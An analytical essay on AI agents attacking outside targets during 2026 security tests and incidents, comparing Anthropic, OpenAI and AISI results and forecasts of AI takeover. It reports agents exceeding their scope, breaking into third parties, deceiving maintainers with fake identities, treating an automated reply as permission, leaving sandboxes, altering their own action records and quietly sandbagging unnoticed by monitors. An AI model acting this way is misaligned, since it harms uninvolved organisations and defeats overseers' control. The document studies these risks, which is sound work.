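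In the Hugging Face scenario, the agent can't complete its capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge honestly and has been told that exploiting an unrelated flaw won't count. It can reach the flag only by going through an internal system, out to a simulated Hugging Face and into a private dataset. It can also find notes in which other agents explain how to attack the site. Anthropic kept the exploits simple so that the result would depend more on the agent's willingness to attack than on its skill.

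None of the eight production models attacked. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking attacked in 38% of runs. Ordinary Opus 4.8 never attacked, so this is good evidence that learning to reward hack can make a model willing to attack an outsider. The result also fits OpenAI's account of how training had rewarded its own models for going out of bounds. But it does not show how much accidental reward hacking in normal training would produce the same effect.

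Anthropic's uncertainty range for the variant, roughly 26% to 52%, is consistent with 19 attacks in 50 runs. If each production model also had 50 runs, any one of them could have a true attack rate of up to about 6%.

Mythos 5's zero is surprising given its 82% in the CTF scenario. The warning that an unrelated exploit would not count may have removed the reason to attack. The attack also has several stages, and an agent that refuses any of them never reaches Hugging Face.

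### OpenAI's decoy test

In the hardest ExploitGym tasks, OpenAI planted a second copy of the flag on services in the surrounding test infrastructure that were not part of the assignment. Breaking into one of these decoy services takes about as much effort as solving an easier ExploitGym task. OpenAI ran its safeguards in observation-only mode, so they did not block the agents.

At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on a decoy in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI had given the rate as 56% two days before publishing that figure. According to the launch announcement, which Gooding quotes, Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases. Astra never attacked a decoy, and it solved the assigned task legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

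Astra's result of zero attacks on the decoys is unlikely to be luck. OpenAI also reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on this test, which implies at least 400 runs. If the zero attacks were counted over those same runs, Astra's true attack rate is below about 1%.

OpenAI built the test after the Hugging Face incident and says it did not train Astra on decoys designed to match it. Training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the result suggests that the effect of this training extended to the test. But the test had only two planted services, and OpenAI accepts that it is limited evidence about other situations.

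### AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI's test gave Astra a wider choice of targets. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues simulated difficult security exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. They ran each of 100 AI-written scenarios five times, with up to 200 turns per run. The agent usually started from a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. Its instructions listed the networks in scope, which did not include the public internet. AISI ran the test with Astra's cyber classifiers switched off, according to its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

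In a typical severe case, Astra noticed that part of the target's software shared a name with a real open-source project and proposed attacking that project, which nobody had suggested. It researched the maintainer, wrote malicious code, created a fake identity and asked the maintainer to accept the code. In some runs it sent harmless contributions first to build trust.

Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5, tested on a smaller set of scenarios, never attempted a full attack. These rates count only runs in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code. Many runs ended before that point because the agent could not create an account, so the rates might have been higher with more time.

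OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure for Astra, 60 of 499 runs (12%). That figure comes from an earlier, less realistic version of AISI's test.

Souly and colleagues also tested the effect of stating the limits more clearly. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked Astra in early testing, it attempted a full attack in 26 of 50 runs. When they added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49 (8%). AISI had published work in April on how environmental factors affect whether models act against users' intentions, and this comparison shows that one sentence can have a large effect. That rate is still high for an agent with an explicit instruction, though these scenarios were the most likely to provoke an attack.

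In the same ten scenarios, without the added sentence, Astra asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its "best judgement". In 44% of runs it treated this message as approval, sometimes after writing that no human had sent the message. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking is better than attacking without asking, but it protects outsiders only if the agent waits for the operator to answer.

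### Why the two results on Astra differ

Astra's scores differ between the two tests, and so does its ranking against Sol, which did far worse than Astra in OpenAI's test but better in AISI's. A difference in overall strictness can't explain this conflict, and neither can safeguards, since neither test let them block the agent.

The most likely explanation is that the two attacks served different purposes. OpenAI's decoy held the flag, so taking the flag from it was plainly cheating, which Astra's training had penalised. In AISI's simulations, Astra attacked the open-source project to get into the system it had been told to attack. That looks much more like ordinary hacking, and Astra sometimes classed the project as in scope in its reasoning. Training against cheating could therefore stop a model from stealing answers but not from attacking third parties' systems.

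This does not explain why Sol attempted so few full attacks in AISI's test. The model may have lacked the skill or persistence to complete every stage, in which case the gap between the two models reflects capability as well as willingness.

Astra may also have been holding back in OpenAI's test. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model quietly underperformed on AI safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An agent that isn't trying hard to get the flag has little reason to attack a decoy. There is no direct evidence that this happened in the decoy test, but if it did, the zero result is less reassuring. An outside review, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argues more generally that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour could be a warning sign.

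AISI's test is more informative than OpenAI's about how agents choose targets. OpenAI's testers planted the forbidden targets, and the agent only had to leave them alone. In AISI's test, the agent had to find a target, decide that attacking it would help, and work out how to reach it.

### Evaluation awareness

All these tests have the same weakness, which is that a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. Let w be the share of runs in which the model concludes that its targets are fake. If it attacks at rate a in those runs and at rate b in the others, the measured rate is

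r = w·a + (1 − w)·b.

Anthropic's CTF results suggest b is close to zero for its models, at least judging by their written reasoning. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did serious harm only when they had called the environment a simulation. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and were less likely to act on it when they did.

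If b is zero, the model attacks only when it judges its targets to be fake, so its attack rate on the real internet depends on how often it makes that judgement there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model calls 90% of simulations fake and attacks in 80% of those runs. Its measured rate is 72%. If it mistook the real internet for a simulation 10% of the time, its rate there would be 8%. However, Mythos 5 made this mistake throughout the PyPI incident. A model that calls its targets fake because this justifies an attack may do so just as readily when they are real, and a more convincing simulation would then change little.

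The evidence on whether poor realism drove Astra's attacks is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that Astra sometimes cited genuine errors in the simulation to justify an attack. But it also invented errors, in one case calling a 64-character string fake because it had counted only 63 characters, and it attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. If poor realism had been driving the attacks, the attack rate would probably have fallen in the improved version of the test, but it rose. Other changes between the versions could explain the increase, so it is only weak evidence against poor realism as the cause.

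Awareness of being tested can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that suspects a trap may avoid it. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo therefore considers the low rates of misbehaviour it measured weak evidence about the model's alignment. In the decoy test, Astra's reasoning about grading was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. Sol also reasoned about how the decoy had been set up, and it still attacked in more than half of the runs. But Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, so Astra may have had suspicions it didn't write down.

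### Auditors that provoke the behaviour

Anthropic's auditor simulates a network and also tries to bring out bad behaviour. The company says the resulting rates of such behaviour are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce.

Restarts can also raise the measured attack rate. If an auditor can rewind a run and retry until the model attacks, a 10% chance of attack per attempt becomes a 41% chance of at least one attack in five independent attempts. Souly and colleagues report only occasional restarts in AISI's test, for example when Astra had noticed a mistake in the simulation. They also checked the prompts and found nothing that encouraged an attack.

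The choice of scenarios has a larger effect. Souly and colleagues asked for situations likely to provoke an attack, and OpenAI picked the tasks that models were least able to solve. This is a sensible way to find a rare behaviour, but the rates apply to agents that are already stuck, and Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in normal use.

### What product safeguards would stop

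The simulations measure what a model does when nothing blocks it. Anthropic ran its products' safeguards on the transcripts of its first three real incidents to see what they would have blocked. The cyber classifiers reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. When given only the model's actions, they still flagged more than 40% of the turns, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session.

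Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before the agent takes it, was less consistent. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The internal research model's attack looked like normal CTF work, which auto mode is instructed to allow. After a denial, Opus 4.7 usually stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was denied again.

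If an agent attacked an unassigned target during routine work, there would be no offensive instructions for a classifier to detect, so the classifier would have to recognise the attack from the agent's actions alone.

### Tests with no offensive task

Self-initiated targeting can occur only when nobody has given the agent an offensive task, which excludes every CTF. Anthropic's coding scenario meets this condition because its agents were doing software engineering, data and machine learning work, or server maintenance. Seven of the eight models sometimes tried to get out of the sandbox, and the high rates show that an agent can start attacking the systems around it without a hacking assignment. But the tasks were impossible to complete inside the sandbox, and the sandbox belonged to whoever was running the agent, not to an outsider.

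OpenAI has a milder test of the same kind, in which an agent doing office work meets a barrier such as a refused login. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes. In another test, an agent with a browsing task found a message board full of improper instructions, such as instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. This second test measures whether an agent will follow improper instructions it comes across, rather than whether it picks a target itself.

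The test closest to everyday use replayed 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last turn, let Astra and Sol complete it with simulated tools, and had a monitor grade the results. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). In one case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it wrote directly to a database after being denied access through the normal route. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did, even though it had fewer flags overall.

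None of the four examples that OpenAI describes involved a break-in at another organisation. Few of these tasks probably offered both a reason and an opportunity to attack one, so the low rates are weak evidence of what an agent would do if it had both. Testers could measure this directly by giving agents a routine task like the bicycle shop's search for missing pictures, putting what they need on a supplier's locked server, and counting the break-ins. If no agent broke in during a test as large as OpenAI's, the true rate in that situation would probably be below 1 in 18,000.

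## What the cases share and where they differ

Designers choose the circumstances of a simulation, so only the real cases can show which circumstances have led agents to attack outsiders. The table compares the 2025 espionage campaign with the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed in 2026.

| | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
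| Who set the aim | Human operators | OpenAI's testers | Anthropic's testers | AISI's testers |
| Who chose the target | Human operators | The agents | The agents | The agents |
| Could the agent solve the task as intended? | Yes, in a handful of intrusions | Often not | Two agents lost their targets; unclear for the others | Yes, but a faulty prompt suggested otherwise in some runs |
| Did the instructions state the scope? | Yes, a person entered each target | Yes, only the named flaw counted | No, they said only that there was no internet access | Partly, with no rule about the internet |
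| Safeguards off | None reported; the operators deceived Claude | Cyber classifiers, product instructions and automatic review of actions | Cyber classifiers | Cyber classifiers |
| What the agent said about reality | Not reported; operators had called the work defensive | Hugging Face was real and out of scope | Simulated (Mythos 5); real but permitted (Opus 4.7); a replica, then real (internal model); not discussed (Opus 4.6) | Mixed; it called its human targets "personas" |
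| Level | Directed | Out-of-scope | Out-of-scope | Out-of-scope |

In each of the 2026 incidents, a person gave the agents an offensive task. To finish it, the agents attacked victims no one had told them to attack.

The agents gave such different accounts of what was real that they can't all have mistakenly believed their targets were fake. *AI Safety* (2026), which discusses all three sets of incidents, concludes that in many of them the agents sensed they were doing something bad and rationalised it. That fits Mythos 5 and some of OpenAI's agents, but Opus 4.7 rarely considered whether it had permission.

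OpenAI's agents had the clearest limit, but that limit may have given them a reason to attack. Because only the named flaw counted, an agent with an impossible task could pass only by fooling whatever checked how it had reached its goal. A direct order not to attack worked much better on Mythos 5 in the reruns by Järviniemi and colleagues.

The Hugging Face case also tests the four-level scale, which is based only on what a person decided. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of the 30 agents they sampled had received work from a single coordinating agent, either directly or through other agents. They note that agents may have taken such requests for instructions. An agent that attacks on another agent's orders plays a smaller part in choosing the target, but the attack is still out-of-scope targeting because no person authorised the target.

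### Blocked tasks

All the 2026 incidents involved an offensive task, disabled classifiers, a route to the internet and long runs. Most of the agents were also stuck. Because these conditions occurred together, the incidents alone can't show which condition mattered most.

Mythos 5's attack through PyPI may be an exception to the pattern of stuck agents. Anthropic is unsure whether the test's designers meant the agent to publish a malicious package, but finds it plausible. If they did, Mythos 5 was following the intended plan, but on the real internet instead of in the test environment.

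Being stuck is not enough to make an agent attack. Of OpenAI's tasks, 22% had never been solved by any model. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 of them had an unsolved one. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, so at least five in six of those 4,400 did not. But many of the agents that didn't attack never found the message board, so they had less opportunity to do so.

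### Attacks without an offensive task

Two of OpenAI's training runs from May 2026, the spreadsheet task and the search for a protein file, don't fit the pattern because the agents had no offensive task. Both count as self-initiated targeting, although the first agent attacked only OpenAI's own systems and the second used a stranger's token that anyone could have found.

A third case is harder to classify. One of the agents that used strangers' Hugging Face tokens on 26 May also built a small web proxy (a program that passes internet traffic along) on the site. OpenAI describes the agents' work only as an unrelated research workload, so the task may or may not have been offensive.

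Anthropic found related behaviour when it trained models to use computers and websites for tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. When a task was faulty and had no available solution, the models sometimes guessed large numbers of passwords, reset the passwords of other accounts or bypassed logins. The websites were mock-ups, so no outsider was harmed.

In all of these cases where the task is known, the agent could not finish it in the intended way. Being blocked therefore seems to be a more consistent feature of the cases than having an offensive task. This is tentative because companies investigate agents that misbehave but seldom publish examples of agents that got stuck and gave up. An offensive task may still affect how far an agent goes. In the known cases where the task was not offensive, agents did no more to outsiders than use exposed tokens, while all the confirmed break-ins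 at outside organisations came from security tests.

Another case casts some doubt on the idea that agents exceed their limits only to finish their work. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports that an early version of Mythos Preview escaped from a constrained environment and then publicised its exploit on public websites. Publicising the exploit is hard to explain as a way to complete a task, though it was not an attack.

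### Faulty tests

Some commentators blame the people who ran the tests. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that there was no "rogue" agent at OpenAI, because systems built for ExploitGym are supposed to get round network restrictions and break into servers. He thinks the problem was OpenAI's "sloppiness". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that experts say OpenAI is wrongly blaming the technology, and cites Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that security experts pointed to the flaw in the test environment, without which the agents might never have got out. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* makes a similar point about the British case, that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own but are easy to set up to attack.

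The best support for this view comes from Anthropic, which believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

Isolation would have prevented the attacks whatever the models were like, so the lack of it doesn't show that the models were blameless. Most of the models in AISI's test had open internet access and didn't attack anyone. Newport also overlooks that the ExploitGym tasks were narrow and that none of them included attacking Hugging Face.

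Saxe, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, says that better planning could have limited the Hugging Face breach, but also that models have become powerful enough for failures in testing to spill into real systems. Such failures will probably recur. Justin Cappos, a professor quoted in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, argues that competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls unilaterally. Ordinary workplaces, like laboratories, also have faulty set-ups, including missing files, impossible requests and accounts with too much access.

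Testers could settle much of this dispute by putting agents on a simulated internet with solvable tasks and an explicit ban on outside systems. If the attacks almost disappeared, the tests' critics would be largely right. The evidence so far partly supports the critics, because adding one sentence about scope sharply reduced GPT-6 Astra's attacks in AISI's simulations. Some attacks continued, but those tasks were still very hard.

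### Known failings with worse consequences

Anthropic holds that its incidents were serious but did not involve "a new kind of misalignment". It had already seen biased reasoning and recklessness in milder forms. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had used low-level access to a computer's running programs to search for users' credentials. But the incidents changed Anthropic's view of how much harm such failings can do. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) considered the Hugging Face attack far from the worst misbehaviour that safety researchers fear.

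Anthropic mainly argues that in each run a single agent was pursuing its assigned task, with no coordination, no further goals and no attempts to evade oversight.

These reassurances apply less well to the other incidents. OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack and some altered records of their own actions, although Wijk and colleagues found that they rarely tried to deceive people. AISI's test involved contact between agents and an attempt to deceive maintainers. Deceiving a victim is still worrying, even though it is different from evading the people who run the test.

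Some of OpenAI's agents put the group ahead of their own tasks. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early so that the others could learn about the scorer. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," it wrote. "Sacrifice rational." This looks like a goal beyond the assigned task, but the agent may have thought it was giving up very little, because it believed that seeing the flag had already spoiled its chance of a pass.

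Anthropic also says that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, so calling the failings "known" is less reassuring than it sounds. The company had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and had no permitted solution. In its simulations of coding work, most of the models also sometimes tried to leave their sandbox. This gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's view that the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

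An agent that kept attacking after its task was finished or cancelled would be strong evidence against Anthropic's reading. The early version of Opus 4.6 came closest to this, but its attempt to abort the task had failed, so the task was still open. The assessment could also change if METR finds in its investigation that a model hid its actions from the testers.

### Whether the attacks were unprompted

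Others think AI agents have already begun to attack unprompted. AISI says its incident was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting". OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of an automated group of agents "acting offensively without authorization". In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander grants that the attack was in some sense unsurprising, because AIs have cheated on benchmarks for years and have recently become excellent hackers. But he argues that playing it down as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point.

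Oliver Buckley, a professor of cyber security at Loughborough University, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* that the model did not "go rogue" in the science-fiction sense. Experts in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* say that the models were pursuing a goal humans had given them, in ways nobody had anticipated. But Buckley thinks the incident differs from earlier cases in which AI helped people attack, because the model treated the internet as just another obstacle.

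The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree over the word "unprompted". All the 2026 incidents were unprompted in the sense that nobody had named the victim, but the agent in every break-in had been given an offensive task. The closest to an exception is the agent that used a stranger's token to look for a protein file. No agent is known to have attacked without any task at all.

The forecast depends on how these cases are interpreted. If agents attack outsiders only during offensive work, the risk is largely confined to security testing and to people who use agents for crime. If being blocked on a task is enough to prompt an attack, the risk extends to any agent that does long, difficult work with internet access.

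Sceptics would have good reason to change their minds if an agent doing office or coding work broke into an outside organisation and the full record showed that no person or other agent had suggested it. Evidence for the sceptics' view would have to come from many ordinary tasks in which agents got stuck and could have broken into a stranger's system but didn't. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but this is only mildly reassuring because victims can easily miss an intrusion, as at least two victims in Anthropic's cases did.

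### Human misuse as the larger danger

Another objection is that attention to agents that attack targets no one assigned distracts from people who use AI to attack on purpose. OpenAI comes close to this position, though it does not rank the two dangers. It warns that attackers will refine groups of offensive agents and direct them at organisations, in attacks more sophisticated than the one on Hugging Face.

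The number of victims supports the objection. The test agents got into the systems or accounts of roughly ten outsiders, including Hugging Face, while human attackers used AI agents to breach over 100 companies in a single campaign reported in 2026. Criminals also choose victims they can profit from and try to do damage, whereas many of the test agents' victims lost little.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili had made the opposite case in April, before the summer's disclosures. They urged policymakers to ask what a highly capable model will do when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits, as well as what a criminal might ask it to do. In an AISI test they cite, Mythos Preview did not start sabotaging research on its own, but when the test began with sabotage already under way, the model continued it at twice the rate of its predecessors. The summer's incidents support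 their argument that misuse is not the only danger, but do not show that loss of control is the larger one.

A reliable count of the harm from each source would help settle the question, but the two sources overlap, so the count would be hard to produce. A criminal who runs an open-weight model gives it an offensive task and internet access, and runs it without classifiers, under much the same conditions as in the tests. If the agent then attacks a hospital that the criminal never meant to target, investigators will probably record an ordinary crime. Some attacks now counted as misuse could therefore include targets that no person chose.

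## Forecasts so far and what a rate calculation can add

Most forecasters have asked when AI agents will be able to carry out serious attacks, and few have asked whether agents will attack targets that no person gave them. Events have already settled several forecasts about skill, but most forecasts about behaviour are still open or too vague to score.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey about the year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior and expecting fast progress. Half thought machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Even so, their median forecast for Cybench, a set of hacking competition tasks, was 20 percentage points too low.

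Eight people answered each of the two questions in the table below as part of the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* on the forecasting site Metaculus. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives a third set of predictions, made in April 2025 for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

| Question about the end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | Metaculus | Dean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Cybench score | 62% | 70.3% | 80% | 82% |
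| Will OpenAI rate a model's cyber risk medium or higher? | 60% | 85% | no forecast | Yes |

Dean came closest on Cybench but had a few more months of evidence. He was also forecasting the score of the best model inside any company, with ten tries at each answer, so the match with a published score is partly luck.

A common way to score a yes-or-no forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On the question about OpenAI's rating, the survey scores 0.16 and Metaculus 0.02. One question is too few to show which group forecasts better.

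The survey's Cybench forecasts were inaccurate for two main reasons, judging by the few dozen respondents who explained their answers. Some did not extend the existing trend, and others expected companies to withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for model autonomy, which covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown. The median respondent gave this a 65% chance, and OpenAI did raise the rating. But the rating describes what a model can do, so even this question did not cover whether a model would try to avoid shutdown.

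### From a trend to a date

If a model's time horizon is H₀ now and the horizon doubles every T months, it will reach a target H after

d = T · log₂(H/H₀)

months. AISI's 14-hour horizon from mid-2026 would have to double about 3.5 times to reach a working month of 160 hours. That takes 10 months at a doubling time of 2.9 months, the rate AISI's results imply for large token budgets. At AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months it takes 17 months, and at its older estimate of 8 months it takes 28. The same starting point therefore gives dates from spring 2027 to late 2028.

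AISI warns that its fitted curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and the strongest models of spring 2026 were already above it. AISI also expected its Zero Energy range to stay unsolved for much longer than it did.

Dean's forecast rises much faster than any of these trends because its scenario assumes that AI will greatly speed up AI research. It gives the best model a horizon of 5 hours in December 2026 and 200,000 hours a year later, or about 15 doublings. AISI's 14 hours is in the same range as Dean's figure for 2026, but a closer comparison isn't possible because Dean measures the time a team of five would need, at a 50% success rate, on tasks harder than those in competitions.

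Whichever curve a forecaster picks, it gives a date only for a skill.

### Forecasts of attacks and damage

In May 2025, the NCSC judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely to appear by 2027. In November 2026, Google announced what it believes is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. This attack may not count as "advanced", because the attackers exploited flaws that software makers had already fixed. Even if it does, one such attack would not make the forecast unreasonable, because "unlikely" in UK intelligence assessments conventionally means a probability of about 25% to 35%. The NCSC was right that AI would help skilled attackers find zero-days.

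In *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether such an attack would disrupt essential services in large economies before July 2026. The 67 forecasters' final estimate was 4%, and no such attack occurred. That low figure is a weak test of their judgement, because by a question's last day there is almost no time left for the event to happen.

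The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports an expert survey from May and June 2026 about AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050 and, if one happens, a 50% chance that it will come by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance by 2035. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

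None of these three forecasts depends on who picks the target, so an attack directed by a criminal could settle each of them. None of the summer's test incidents did enough damage to count towards the expert panel's question.

### Forecasts about what agents will do

METR came closest to anticipating the events of summer 2026. Between 16 February and 16 March, it assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make such a deployment hard to remove, but expected that to change substantially within months.

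In July, OpenAI's agents organised the attack on Hugging Face without anyone's approval. An outside shutdown probably stopped all the main coordinators at once, which fits METR's view that such groups were still fragile. However, the word "plausibly" in the forecast could mean 20% or 70%, so nobody can score it. METR was also assessing the risk to the AI companies' own systems, but the worst damage happened elsewhere.

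Dean did estimate the chance of a similar danger, that an AI could seize enough of its company's computers to run work that nobody monitors. He put it at 1% for December 2026 and 80% for December 2027. These are chances of success if the AI tries, so they are forecasts of capability. A poll of about ten people at a security workshop suggested that taking control of a well-protected server would require a hacking horizon of roughly 3,000 hours.

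The 1% estimate now looks too low. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes OpenAI's statement that between 13 and 19 July agents gained "full administrator access to a research cluster". This may not meet Dean's definition, since OpenAI has not said whether the agents ran anything unmonitored there. OpenAI's systems may also have been less secure than those in the poll question. But the agents gained this access with time horizons far below 3,000 hours.

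Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, published her own view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) at the end of August. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating known six months earlier. The figure describes how far behaviour had moved, not the probability of takeover. She forecasts that agents will probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

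That forecast is about capability too. Cotra says only one thing about behaviour, which is that another jump of the same size could motivate agents to try very hard. She placed third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, but before the investigation she wrongly assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and were looking for answers to their tasks. A good record of forecasting benchmarks may therefore be little help in judging what agents do.

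Her forecast may also be hard to check, because a successful hidden deployment would leave little evidence. Platformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who doubts that OpenAI's agents set one up after the attack but says the public evidence doesn't rule it out.

The most alarming forecast came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be powerless to stop them.

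Christiano gave numbers a week later in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he put the odds of an AI takeover within three years near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps.

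These numbers are consistent. A constant annual risk of 10% would add up to 27% over three years, and reaching 50% takes about 21% a year, which fits "significantly" above 10%. If only a superintelligent AI could take over, a risk above 10% and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence imply a chance above 30% that superintelligence, once built, takes over within the year. That last probability is the part of his forecast that depends on behaviour, and there is no past record to test it against. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the board member changed his mind partly because of hundreds of new mathematical results produced by AI, which are evidence of capability.

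An AI takeover would presumably involve attacks on targets that no person chose, but such attacks could also become common without a takeover, so forecasting them requires a separate method.

### A simple model of incident rates

One approach is to split the number of incidents into four parts:

I = N · r · a · s.

I is the expected number of successful attacks on unassigned targets, N is the number of agent runs, and r is the share of runs that put the agent in a risky situation, such as being stuck on a task while having a way into someone else's system. The chance that an agent in that situation attacks is a, and the chance that the attack succeeds is s. In the terms used for the cases, r mostly reflects opportunity, a reflects propensity and s reflects capability.

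Suppose people run a million agents like the bicycle shop's in a year, one run in 1,000 is risky, the agent attacks in 2% of those risky runs, and one attack in ten succeeds. The model then gives 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2 break-ins that year.

The multiplication is exact if each share comes from the runs that reached the previous stage, but it can be badly wrong if the shares come from different tests. For example, half of the risky runs might use a model that attacks 40% of the time and succeeds in half of those attacks, while the other half use a model that attacks 2% of the time and succeeds in 5% of those attacks. The average attack rate is 21% and the average of the two success rates is 27.5%, which multiply to 5.8%. The true share of risky runs that end in a break-in is 10%, because the model that attacks more often also succeeds in a larger share of its attacks.

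### Why two measured rates differ 5,000-fold

The two best sets of real counts come from AISI and Anthropic. AISI counted runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In its first search, Anthropic found six runs in which Claude got into a real organisation's systems.

| Source | Runs | Runs with an incident | Rate | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
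| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to about 7% |
| Anthropic's first search | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% | 0.002% to 0.009% |

The 7% limit comes from the rule of three (3/n), as in the simulations, and applies to the five models as a group. If each had about nine runs, any one of them could have a true rate as high as 28%. Even a model with Mythos 5's rate would have no incidents in nine runs about 12% of the time.

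Mythos 5's rate in AISI's test is about 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's search, largely because AISI's figure is roughly a, while Anthropic's is the whole product r · a · s. Every agent in AISI's test had a hard task and open internet access, so r was close to 1, and AISI counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. Anthropic's search covered many tasks and several models, and in most of those runs Claude probably had a task it could solve or no open internet connection.

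The two results could come from agents equally willing to attack. If agents in Anthropic's risky runs attacked 21% of the time and half of their attacks succeeded, only about 57 risky runs among the 141,006 would be enough to produce six break-ins. The 50% success rate is an assumption. Anthropic's search may also have missed cases, as it did with the January incident.

So AISI's 21% is weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would attack during ordinary work, and Anthropic's 0.004% does not show that Claude is safe when it gets stuck. A forecaster has to estimate how common risky situations are in a new setting before applying either rate there, and no one has published that number for everyday use.

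### How growth can outrun better behaviour

Agents can become better behaved while the number of attacks goes up. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, severely harmful action fell from 82% of runs for Mythos 5 to 33% for Mythos 5.1. If N rises 4.6-fold while a falls by that proportion, and r and s stay the same, the number of incidents changes by a factor of

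4.6 × 33/82 ≈ 1.9.

To keep the number level, the attack rate would have had to fall to about 18%.

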